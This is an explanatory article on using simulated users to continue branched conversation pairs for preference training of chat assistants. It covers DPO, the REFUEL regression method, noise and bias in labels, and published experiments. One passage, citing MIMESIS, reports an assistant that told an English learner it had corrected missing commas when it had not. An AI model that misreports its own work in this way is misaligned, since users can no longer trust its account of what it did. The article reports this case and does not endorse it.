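# Simulated users as the source of continuations for branched conversation pairs

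## Branched conversation pairs and simulated users

A branched conversation pair is a piece of training data for an AI chat assistant. A developer makes two copies of a conversation up to some point, gives each a different next reply from the assistant, and continues both to the end. The reply that led to the better ending becomes the example to follow, and the other becomes the example to avoid. The user's side of both continuations is usually written by a second language model instructed to act as the user, so the quality of the training data depends largely on that model.

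Developers simulate continuations because a reply can look good on its own and still lead to a poor conversation. Suppose a user asks vaguely for an essay on climate change. Reply A is a full draft, while reply B asks who will read the essay. Anyone who sees only these two replies will probably favour A, because it already contains an essay. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary preference data has this problem throughout, because annotators rank replies without seeing what follows and so tend to favour complete answers that presume too much.

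In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) describe a user who wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code straight away, but the code also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asked about such choices first. A language-model judge of helpfulness scored the code higher, but when Wu and colleagues simulated the next two or three turns before scoring, the reply that asked first scored much higher. They chose this single example to check that their scores behave as intended, but it shows the effect that the whole method relies on.

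### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of two replies to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from an old statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every reply has a hidden reward, and that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues then asked what the best possible model would look like if it had to earn a high reward without straying far from a reference model. In that model, the reward of a reply equals a multiple of the log of how much more probable the reply has become, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both replies answer the same prompt, so that term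 cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimize directly:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid s)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid s)}\right)\right]$$

- $s$ is the prompt. In a conversation, it is everything up to the turn where the assistant must reply.
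- $y_w$ is the chosen reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. $D$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid s)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to reply $y$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this training began.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how firmly training holds the model near the reference.
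- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Each update raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks opposite to their labels. This weighting is sensible when the labels are right, but it can give wrong labels more influence than correct ones. If the model has learned from other data to rank a pair correctly, with a margin of 2 inside $\sigma$, a correct label gives the pair a weight of about 0.12, while a wrong label gives it 0.88, more than seven times as much.

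The loss also doesn't depend on the margin of victory. $D$ records only which reply won, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

### How a developer builds a branched pair

1. Cut an existing conversation just before one of the assistant's turns. Everything before the cut is the shared prefix, $s$.
2. Sample two candidate replies to $s$ from the assistant.
3. Copy the prefix and add one reply to each copy. Each copy is now a branch.
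4. Continue each branch. The user simulator writes a user turn, the assistant answers, and the two alternate until the simulator ends the conversation or the turns run out. One such run is a continuation (many papers say "rollout").
5. Pass each finished conversation to a judge, which returns a score. The judge may be a set of software tests, a comparison with a reference text, a model trained to predict human ratings, or another language model with a marking scheme.
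6. Mark the reply with the higher score as chosen and the other as rejected. With several continuations for each branch, compare the averages.

Only the prefix and the two replies go into the preference pair. The continuations exist to produce the label.

Going back to an earlier point is a strong assumption in most of reinforcement learning, since a robot cannot restore the room to how it was. For a language model it costs nothing: the model simply reads the prefix again. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, rely on this, and they built one set of DPO pairs by the recipe above, branching at a random turn of existing dialogues and running both branches to the end. (Their own method, REFUEL, keeps the size of the score difference and not only its sign.)

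### What the simulated user receives

At a minimum, the simulator gets the conversation so far. Gao and colleagues' prompt contains little more than the dialogue and an instruction to pretend to be the user and produce the next question. Most designs add a goal hidden from the assistant. Wu and colleagues give the simulator a finished article that represents what the user would be happy with, and tell it to be lazy and vague in the early turns. In their prompt's example, the user may want a 500-word essay on climate change that covers the past decade and includes references, but should open by asking only for an essay on climate change.

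Researchers have to judge how much the goal should reveal. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that a simulator with no goal is hard to steer towards any task, while one with a fully specified goal just repeats it, so they used a one-line summary of what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues' simulated user has access to the answer it expects. To avoid leaking that answer, they discarded any of the simulated user's turns that contained it.

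Some prompts also describe a persona. One prompt in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) lists the user's demographics between the goal and the conversation so far. The sampling temperature controls how freely the model picks among possible next words. The usual configuration of τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers, sets the agent's temperature to 0.0 and the user's to 0.7, according to *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026). The simulator in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also starts at 0.7, and its temperature rises a little each time the model repeats its previous turn.

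The simulated user is usually a role-playing simulator, a general instruction-tuned model that is only prompted to act like a user. The alternative is a trained simulator, such as UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to write the human side.

One reason to use simulated users is that a real person can't continue both branches independently, whatever the budget. In an ordinary conversation, a user sees and answers only one reply. A person who went through branch A and then started again on branch B would already have read an essay and would have a better idea of what to ask for. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) faces the same problem with drafts that the assistant discarded before showing them, and asks a simulated user how it would have answered each one. A developer could recruit different people for the two branches, but then some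 of the difference in outcome would come from differences between the people.

Human continuations are also expensive. In a separate study with human participants, Wu and colleagues paid each person 10 dollars for a conversation that took 28.4 minutes on average. At that rate, 10,000 pairs with one human continuation in each branch would cost 200,000 dollars and take some 9,500 hours of people's time. Continuations that start halfway through a conversation would be shorter, but each additional continuation per branch would add to the cost. Wu and colleagues call sampling several of them from people during training "costly and impractical".

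### The value of a reply

A single continuation shows one thing that could have happened. The quantity a developer actually wants is the average over everything that could have happened, which is the value of the reply:

$$Q(s,y) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid s, y\right]$$

$R$ is the judge's score for the finished conversation, and the average runs over all continuations that could follow reply $y$ to prefix $s$. The value therefore belongs to a particular user population and a particular assistant. A clarifying question is worth little if the assistant then ignores the answer, or if the users refuse to give one. The gap between two replies is

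$$\Delta = Q(s,y) - Q(s,y')$$

and the correct label is simply the sign of $\Delta$. Gao and colleagues show that the difference between two scores from a shared prefix, one from each branch, is an unbiased estimate of this gap: it may be far off in any one case, but it is right on average. The guarantee holds for the user who produced the continuations. If that user was a simulator, the estimate is right on average about the simulator.

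In the essay example, the hidden goal is a piece for a school newspaper whose readers are about fourteen. The scores and probabilities below are invented.

| Continuation | What happens after the reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The user mentions the school newspaper, and the assistant rewrites its draft in simpler language. | 0.8 |
| A2 | The user asks only for references and leaves with an essay written for adults. | 0.4 |
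| B1 | The user explains who the readers are, and the first draft suits them. | 0.9 |
| B2 | The user brushes the question off, gets a general essay and gives up. | 0.3 |

Reply B wins if the sampled continuations are A1 and B1, but reply A wins if they are A1 and B2, even though the replies themselves are unchanged. If the simulated user takes the paths A1 and A2 equally often but answers the question properly (B1) four times out of five, then $Q(s,A)$ is 0.60 and $Q(s,B)$ is 0.78, a gap of 0.18 in favour of B. With one continuation for each branch, the label is still wrong whenever B2 is sampled, which happens one time in five.

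### Three sources of randomness

All the differences in the table come from the user's turns, but a score has two other sources of randomness. One is the assistant's later turns, because after A1's request for simpler language the assistant might produce a good rewrite or a clumsy one. The other is the judge, since a language model that scores the same conversation twice may give it different scores.

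Setting the simulator's temperature to zero does not make its turns repeatable. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) did this and also fixed the greeting and the random seed, but the simulated user's first message still differed in 59% of paired runs. Conversation length also varies between runs. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) gave a simulated user the same instructions in repeated runs, and for most tasks the longest run had one to three more user turns than the shortest.

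The best breakdown of the variance comes from a study of voice agents, *EVA-Bench* (2026), which had simulated callers repeat the same scenarios and the judge mark the same calls repeatedly. On the measures that a language model judged, differences between repeat conversations accounted for 40.4 to 80.4% of the variance, and the judge's inconsistency for 5.5 to 37.5%. The paper attributes the larger share to the agents' behaviour. That seems premature, because the simulated caller is also run afresh in each repeat conversation, and the analysis does not separate the caller's effect from the agent's. The results do suggest that a developer should usually spend money on new continuations before paying to have old ones marked again.

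Benchmark papers often report that all this randomness is small. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.70 to 1.21 percentage points when everything was rerun, and 0.79 to 0.95 when only the judge was rerun. But these figures are averages over a whole benchmark, where random variation on separate tasks mostly cancels out, while a preference label depends on one prefix. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), two repeats of the same model differed by an average of 1.1 to 2.3 points overall, but agreed on 74.3 to 92.0% of the individual tasks. After correction for chance, agreement was lowest in chat, the setting with an unscripted conversational partner.

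### Noise and bias

The one wrong label in five is noise from random variation between continuations, and averaging over more of them reduces it. In the essay example, the mean scores settle towards 0.60 and 0.78 with more continuations, so the wrong reply scores higher less often.

Bias is the error that would remain after infinitely many continuations. Suppose that real users have less patience with questions than simulated users do, and answer reply B properly only two times out of five. For real users, $Q(s,B)$ is then 0.54, below the 0.60 of reply A, so the correct label favors A. Averaging over more continuations makes the wrong label more likely. The label would favor B 80% of the time with one continuation per branch, and almost always with a hundred.

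Results differ between simulators by more than chance is likely to explain. Naous and colleagues had the same assistant, GPT-4o, solve coding and maths problems for two simulated users. It succeeded 74.6% of the time when the user was a role-playing GPT-4o, and 57.4% when it was UserLM-8b. More runs with either simulator would only give a more precise estimate of the success rate with that simulator. Such a difference need not make any labels wrong, though. If a simulator inflates both branches' scores by the same amount, the error cancels in $\Delta$ and the label still favours the better reply.

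The damage comes from bias that favours one kind of reply. *MIMESIS* (2026) gives a small example in which an assistant told a learner of English that it had corrected some missing commas when it had not. The real learner accepted this and carried on chatting. Three frontier models, each playing the learner, all objected to the inconsistency. They were right about the commas, and a developer might well prefer an assistant that had to face such users. But in a branched pair, their objection would count against that reply even though the real learner never made it, and it would probably appear in every continuation.

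## REFUEL: one simulated continuation for each branch

Noise is easier to deal with than that kind of bias, because it can be reduced by running many continuations of each branch and averaging the scores before choosing a winner. REFUEL ("regressing the relative future"), which Gao and colleagues published in 2024, uses only one continuation per branch and leaves the averaging to training. The model learns to predict the difference between the two branches' scores rather than just which reply won, and a good predictor of noisy differences learns their average.

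### The algorithm

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the developer uses the current assistant, $\pi_t$, to build a fresh dataset, and then trains on that dataset to get $\pi_{t+1}$. In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, each item in the dataset took five steps:

1. Take an opening question from an existing collection and draw a conversation length $H$ at random, from one to five turns. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it.
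2. Have the current assistant and the simulated user hold a conversation of that length.
3. Draw one of the $H$ turns at random. Everything before the assistant's reply at that turn is the shared prefix $s$, and the reply itself is $y$.
4. Return to the prefix, sample another reply $y'$ from the same assistant, and continue from there to turn $H$. The rest of the original conversation serves as the continuation of $y$.
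5. Score both finished conversations with a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings. Call the scores $R$ and $R'$.

The developer then looks for the model $\pi$ that makes this quantity as small as possible on average over the dataset:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right)-\left(R-R'\right)\right)^2$$

The two logarithms measure how far training has moved the probability of each reply, so their difference measures how far training has moved $y$ relative to $y'$. The positive number $\eta$ sets how large this relative move should be for a given difference in scores.

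The formula comes from the same argument as DPO, with two changes. The model must stay close to the previous round's model instead of a fixed reference, and it must maximize the value $Q$ of a reply instead of an immediate reward. The best such model multiplies the previous probability of each reply by $e^{\eta Q(s,y)}$ and a rescaling factor, which cancels between two replies to the same prefix just as the prompt's term did for DPO:

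$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right)=Q(s,y)-Q(s,y')=\Delta$$

Other multi-turn methods estimate $Q$ with a critic, a second network that predicts how well a conversation will turn out. REFUEL has no critic, and *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with ArCHer and MTPO, which need one. Omitting the critic saves a lot of memory when it would itself be a large language model.

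Step 2 matters because of what Gao and colleagues call covariate shift. If the prefixes come from another model's conversations, the assistant practises on situations it may rarely get into. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maths tutor that makes a small error early in a lesson. The student objects or gets confused, and the tutor has to recover from its own mistake, which it can't have learned to do from records of faultless lessons.

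### Why one continuation is enough on average

Suppose reply A always leads to a score of 0.5, while reply B leads to 1.0 with probability 0.4 and to 0.3 otherwise. The value of B is then 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, so B is better by 0.08.

B is ahead by 0.5 in 40% of pairs of continuations and behind by 0.2 in the other 60%. No single pair shows a difference of 0.08, but the average difference is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is exactly the gap.

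The same holds for any two replies. A final score has the expected value $Q$ by definition, so the difference between the two scores, $D = R - R'$, has the expected value $\Delta$. If the model predicts some number $f$ for the difference, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-D)^2\right]=(f-\Delta)^2+\mathrm{Var}(D)$$

The variance of $D$ doesn't depend on $f$, so it makes the loss larger without changing where the loss is smallest, which is at $f=\Delta$. Least squares therefore recovers the conditional mean even with one continuation per branch.

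With limited data, however, noise still does harm. The standard deviation of $D$ in the example is 0.34, more than four times the gap. Estimating the gap with a standard error of half its size would take about 74 pairs of continuations, and REFUEL uses one. The rest of the evidence has to come from other prefixes where a similar choice arises. A model might train on many conversations where the choice is between a clarifying question and a finished draft, and learn from them when asking is the better choice.

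REFUEL therefore needs many prefixes (Gao and colleagues had about 64,000 training items in each round) and a model that can express the gap as a function of the prefix and the replies. The model must also generalize, because a large network can memorize the noisy difference for each pair, and then the noise doesn't average out. If B is better for a reason specific to one unusual conversation, a single continuation is unlikely to reveal it.

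### What the performance theorem assumes

Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the whole procedure. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average final score of conversations that the assistant $\pi$ conducts, and let $\pi^*$ be any other assistant to compare it with. After $T$ rounds, at least one of the models $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ satisfies

$$J(\pi_t)\ge J(\pi^*)-H\cdot O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon\,C_y\,C_s}\right)$$

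Here $\varepsilon$ bounds from above the average squared error of the fitted differences in every round. The error is measured against the true gap $\Delta$, not the noisy scores, so the theorem assumes that the regression has already averaged out the noise. Its conclusion applies if one continuation per branch was enough for this, but it doesn't establish how much data that takes.

The other two constants describe coverage. $C_s$ is the largest factor by which $\pi^*$ is more likely than the model in training to reach some prefix, and $C_y$ is the corresponding factor for replies. Both must be finite. If the assistant never asks clarifying questions, REFUEL has no continuations of them to learn from, and the theorem gives no guarantee relative to an assistant that does ask. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that REBEL, the single-reply regression method on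 which Gao and colleagues built REFUEL, preserves coverage when each round uses fresh samples from the current model. This supports the assumption that $C_y$ is finite, but the result doesn't extend to the prefixes that an assistant creates by its own earlier replies, because REBEL takes its prompts from a fixed source.

The theorem also assumes that training starts from a model that picks its replies uniformly at random, which nobody would do in practice. This assumption looks harmless because the proof uses it only to limit the distance between $\pi^*$ and the first model, and the coverage assumption limits that distance too.

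A more practical difficulty is that the guarantee applies to some round without identifying which. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports a five-round test of REBEL to check a prediction that such regression can become "increasingly degenerate" as training continues. Six of the eight benchmark scores peaked before the last round. The declines were small (the first score rose from 40.8 to 43.8 by round three and ended at 42.9), but a developer who kept the final model would usually not have kept the best one.

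Finally, $J$ is the score with the simulated user. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how far this score can differ from the score with real users. If $\delta_i$ measures how much the simulated and the real user differ in their choice of next message at turn $i$, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward at a turn, then

$$\left|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right|\le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

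If the difference per turn is constant, this limit grows with the square of the conversation's length. Wang and colleagues emphasize the quadratic growth, but it arises because their formula allows for a reward at every turn. When a conversation receives one score at the end, as in REFUEL and in their own training procedure, the same reasoning gives a limit that grows only linearly with length. In both cases, the formula gives the most damage possible, not the amount to expect.

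### Regression and hard labels

DPO discards the size of the score difference, and this can change which reply the model learns to prefer. In the example, B has the higher value but loses 60% of single comparisons, so 60% of the labels are wrong.

More data of the same kind makes this worse. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the Bradley–Terry likelihood for preference data, which is highest when $\sigma$ of the model's margin equals the frequency of wins. B wins with frequency 0.4, so the best-fitting margin for B over A is $\ln(0.4/0.6)$, or about −0.41. Gao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 in their DPO runs with simulated continuations. At that setting, a model that fits this margin perfectly would divide the reference model's ratio of B's probability to A's by about 58. REFUEL's regression would multiply the same ratio by about 2.2 if $\eta$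 is 10, as in the second round of their experiment.

A developer who wants to keep hard labels can average several scores before comparing the branches. With three continuations of B, the mean falls below 0.5 only if all three score 0.3, since a single 1.0 lifts it to 0.53. The probability of three low scores is 0.6³, so the share of wrong labels drops from 60% to 21.6%. If the developer instead labels each of the three comparisons separately and takes a majority vote, the label is wrong 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for a single comparison.

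This reversal doesn't happen with every pair. In the essay example from the previous section, the reply with the higher value also won most single comparisons, so enough hard labels would have taught the model the right preference. The reversal happens when one reply usually does slightly worse but occasionally does much better. Clarifying questions plausibly have this pattern, because they take a little of most users' time and save a few users from a completely unsuitable answer.

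Regression also has a weakness, because it relies on the size of the gaps between the judge's scores. In the example, B is better only if the step from 0.5 to 1.0 is worth more than one and a half times the step from 0.3 to 0.5. It is two and a half times as large on the judge's scale, but reward models are not obviously that well calibrated. Because the loss squares its errors, a few extreme scores can also dominate training. Hard labels avoid these problems. A developer who trusts the judge to rank conversations, but not to measure how much better one is than another, has a reason to use hard labels, preferably after averaging.

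### Experiments with Llama-3.1-70B as the user

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-it, a small chat model from Meta, for two rounds. The opening questions came from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-70B-it simulated the user, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored the conversations. To test the trained model, they generated five-turn conversations from 500 new prompts and used GPT-4 to compare them with the original 8B model's conversations.

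The baselines used DPO or REBEL. Their prefixes came either from existing conversations or from conversations between the assistant and the simulated user. Some baselines trained only on the last reply, which needs no continuation, while others branched at any turn and simulated one continuation of each branch. REFUEL is in effect REBEL with self-produced prefixes and simulated continuations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won against the original 8B model.

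| Method | Prefixes | Continuations per branch | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | existing | none | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO | existing | one | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| DPO | own | none | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL | existing | none | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
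| REBEL | existing | one | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REBEL | own | none | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, round 2 | own | one | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-it, no further training | – | – | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Among the four regression rows, simulated continuations add 2.7 points on average with existing prefixes and 2.4 with the assistant's own. Using the assistant's own prefixes instead of existing ones adds about as much. REFUEL has the best average of the trained models and is strongest in the later turns, where a method that looks ahead should have an advantage.

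These differences are small for a test of 500 conversations. With that many, a win rate near 50% has a 95% interval of roughly 4.4 points either way, and Gao and colleagues report no intervals. Averaging over five turns reduces the uncertainty less than five independent samples would, because the turns belong to the same conversations. Their abstract's claim that the 8B model outperforms the 70B model on long dialogues is based on leads of 4.2 and 3.2 points at turns four and five, though the 70B model did better over all five turns.

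Part of the benefit of self-produced prefixes also comes from longer conversations. In the existing data, 54% of conversations had a single turn, compared with 20% in REFUEL's data. Because the branching turn is chosen at random, it is often the last one, and the simulated user says nothing after it. Based on the published length distributions, this happened in about 46% of REFUEL's pairs and about 72% of the pairs with existing prefixes. The experiment may understate what continuations can do, since so many of REFUEL's pairs had no simulated continuation.

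The fairest comparison of regression with hard labels is between the two rows with existing prefixes and one continuation per branch, where REBEL averaged 54.2% and DPO 52.7%. Without continuations, the two methods were almost level (51.5% against 51.6% with existing prefixes, and 54.2% against 53.7% with the assistant's own). The argument about skewed scores would predict this pattern, because a reply at the last turn has no random continuation that could make its win rate misleading, but the differences are too small to confirm the argument.

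Llama-3.1-70B-it simulated the user in both training and testing, so the test could not detect whether the assistant had learned habits suited to this particular simulator. Detecting that would require a test with other simulators or with people. The judge changed from ArmoRM in training to GPT-4 in testing, so the test could detect an assistant that had merely learned to score well with ArmoRM.

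The simulated user was also unrealistic because its prompt always asked for a next question, so it never left satisfied or gave up. Gao and colleagues print one conversation to show how concise their assistant had become. In it, the user asks for the smallest number of square tiles that will cover a floor of 8 m 47 cm by 7 m 77 cm. The assistant converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 centimetres and answers 933, but the correct number is 13,431. The simulated user doesn't object. It takes a figure from the faulty working and asks about tiles of 80 or 85 cm, then of 86 or 90, then 95, then 100. Some real students would have missed the error too, but few would have kept asking about bigger tiles.

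Another experiment replaced the simulator with questions that people had asked in recorded conversations, in their original order. REFUEL beat the original model in 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's HH dialogues and 79.6% on UltraInteract, while the best baselines reached 80.2% and 73.4%. Because the questions were the same whatever the assistant had said, these continuations can't show how a reply changes what a user does next. With such continuations run from existing prefixes, REBEL won 78.6% of comparisons on the HH dialogues but only 34.4% on UltraInteract.

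### Later work

The models in these experiments are now more than two years old, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would affect a current assistant. The idea of regressing on future scores has since spread. *MTSA* (2025), for example, describes a similar loss for training a model to withstand harmful requests that build up over several turns.

Much recent training with simulated users no longer branches conversations partway through. *MIMESIS*, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) and Wang and colleagues all describe training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The developer samples a group of complete conversations for the same task and reinforces the replies in those that score above the group's average. Every reply in a conversation can then contribute to training, whereas REFUEL runs two conversations to compare one pair of replies.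 But a difference in final scores no longer isolates the effect of a single reply, because the conversations may have diverged from the first turn.

The developer must regenerate the assistant's own prefixes as the assistant changes, and other papers raise doubts about whether this is worth the effort. *COBALT* (2026) reports that training on a fixed set of partial conversations about programming tasks was competitive with published results for online training, in which the model keeps generating new conversations. *DRIFT* (2026) also collects its conversations in advance, for maths problems, and reweights them during training. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 64.8% to 68.3%, slightly above an online baseline. For a smaller model, regenerating the conversations once halfway through training improved the average from 60.5% to 61.2%.

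Both results come from tasks with a checkable answer, where feedback on an attempt varies much less than a user's response to a reply. An assistant that starts asking more questions will soon have conversations that are rare in the old data. *DRIFT* acknowledges a similar limit: reweighting can't recover a useful correction the original model never produced.

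## How many simulated continuations a branch needs

REFUEL's loss uses the size of every score difference, so variation between continuations can average out during training. A DPO label records only which reply won, so a developer who uses DPO has good reason to run several continuations of each branch and compare their mean scores. The number needed depends on how far apart the two replies' average scores are and how much scores vary between continuations.

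### The chance that the worse reply wins

Let A be the better reply, so that $\Delta = Q(s,A)-Q(s,B)$ is positive, and run $n$ independent continuations of each branch. If single scores have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the difference between the two mean scores has an average of $\Delta$ and a variance of $(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/n$. Reply B wins when this difference falls below zero. If the difference follows a normal distribution, that happens with probability

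$$P(\text{wrong label})=\Phi\left(\frac{-\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

A pass/fail outcome scored 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and a task that succeeds 70% of the time still has a standard deviation of 0.46. The error rates below are calculated with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both replies.

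| Gap Δ | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 10 | n = 30 | n for a 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34% | 23% | 9% | 1% | 16 |
| 0.2 | 39% | 31% | 19% | 6% | 34 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 40% | 33% | 22% | 136 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for $n$, which gives $n=(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)(1.645/\Delta)^2$, rounded up. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of continuations needed. At a gap of 0.1, labelling 10,000 pairs to this standard would take about 2.7 million simulated continuations.

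The normal approximation can fail badly when $n$ is small and the scores are skewed. In the REFUEL section's example, the better reply, B, usually scores 0.3 but sometimes scores 1.0, while the other reply always scores 0.5. For one continuation, the formula gives an error of 41%, but the true error is 60%. Three continuations reduce the true error to 21.6%, but a fourth raises it to 47.5%, because a single 1.0 among four scores lifts B's mean only to 0.475, which is still below 0.5. By $n = 30$, the formula gives 10% and the true error is 9%.

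The formula also assumes independent runs. If both branches share a simulated user, their scores may rise and fall together, which reduces the variance of the difference. If every continuation has the same hidden goal, a large $n$ only shows which reply suits that one user, so a label for a whole population also needs varied goals.

### Pass/fail outcomes

With pass/fail scores, many comparisons end in a tie. A natural response is to keep only the pairs in which one branch succeeded and the other failed. *PLAYPEN* (Horst, Mazzaccara et al., 2025) does something close to this with dialogue games such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word and the other guesses it. The other player stands in for the user, and a program decides whether the game succeeded, so the judge adds no noise. Each turn of a successful game is paired with an alternative turn that has the same history, which serves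 as the rejected reply.

Suppose reply A leads to success 60% of the time and reply B 50%. With one continuation each, only A succeeds in 30% of cases (0.6 × 0.5), only B succeeds in 20% (0.5 × 0.4), and the remaining half are ties. Keeping only the pairs with opposite outcomes removes the ties, but 40% of the remaining pairs still wrongly favor B.

These wrong labels need not mislead DPO in the long run. The odds that a surviving label is right are

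$$\frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the success rates. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model that DPO assumes, with the log odds of success as the hidden reward. Enough pairs would therefore teach the model to prefer A, which isn't true of the skewed scores above. The same gap also gives cleaner labels near the ends of the scale: with success rates of 95% and 85%, only 23% of the surviving pairs are wrong.

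Horst and colleagues compared their turn-level pairs with dialogue-level pairs, each made up of a whole successful game and a whole unsuccessful game from the same starting point. Both kinds of DPO training began with a model already trained to imitate successful games. The scores combine how often a model completed a game within the rules and how well it played.

| Model and training | Games seen in training | New games |
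|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 19.4 | 24.6 |
| Imitation only | 40.1 | 22.5 |
| Imitation, then dialogue-level DPO | 32.3 | 19.5 |
| Imitation, then turn-level DPO | 33.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| Imitation only | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| Imitation, then dialogue-level DPO | 36.9 | 45.5 |
| Imitation, then turn-level DPO | 38.7 | 50.7 |

Turn-level pairs did better in all four comparisons, but three of the leads were under two points, and there were 87,626 turn-level pairs against 10,123 dialogue-level ones. DPO with either kind of pair made the imitation-trained model worse, and this effect was larger than the difference between the two kinds. Horst and colleagues suspect overfitting and DPO's known tendency to lower the probability of the chosen reply along with that of the rejected one. Wrong labels could also have contributed. Horst and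 colleagues concede that their turn-level pairs treat every turn of a successful game as good, which is wrong when a player makes a mistake and then corrects it. The recorded games also came from many different models, and a turn from which a strong model went on to win may have had much less value for an 8B model.

### Choosing among several candidates

Developers often sample more than two replies to a prefix and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest. This can produce a large margin even when the replies are equally good. If four equally good replies are scored on one continuation each, and the scores follow a normal distribution with σ = 0.5, the expected gap between the best and worst scores is 2.06σ, or about 1.03, all of it noise. Averaging three continuations per reply only reduces the gap to 0.59. The gap also grows with the number of candidates, reaching 1.42 for eight equally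 good replies with one continuation each.

If one of the four replies is truly better than the rest by 0.3, it has the highest score after one continuation each 42% of the time and the lowest 12% of the time. Pairing the highest-scoring reply with the lowest therefore gives the right label for about 78% of the pairs that include the better reply, compared with 66% for a pair chosen in advance. But in the other 45% of cases, the pair consists of two equally good replies and would train the model to prefer one over the other for no reason.

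The winning score is also too high on average, because a reply wins partly through luck. A developer who wants to know how good the chosen reply is should run fresh continuations of it and average only those scores.

### What wrong labels do to DPO

If a share ε of the labels for a given kind of choice is wrong, the best-fitting DPO margin from the REFUEL section is $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$. Without errors, the margin would be infinite. It is 0.68 at an error rate of 34% and about 0.23 at 44%. As long as ε is below one half, noise weakens the learned preference without reversing it.

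Those two error rates are for gaps of 0.3 and 0.1 with a single continuation, and the margins have the same three-to-one ratio. Noisy labels carry information about the size of the gap because a small advantage loses more often than a large one. More continuations make the labels more reliable and raise all the target margins. With 30 per branch, the margin for a gap of 0.3 becomes 4.6. At Gao and colleagues' setting of β = 0.1, a perfect fit would multiply the reference model's ratio of the two replies' probabilities by about 10²⁰, compared with about 900 for a single continuation. Real training stops far short of this, but increasing $n$ without changing β still sets a target further from the reference model.

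As with REFUEL, the noise doesn't average out if the model memorizes individual pairs. Conservative DPO guards against this by treating every label as possibly wrong. If $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ is the ordinary loss at margin $m$, the conservative version is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

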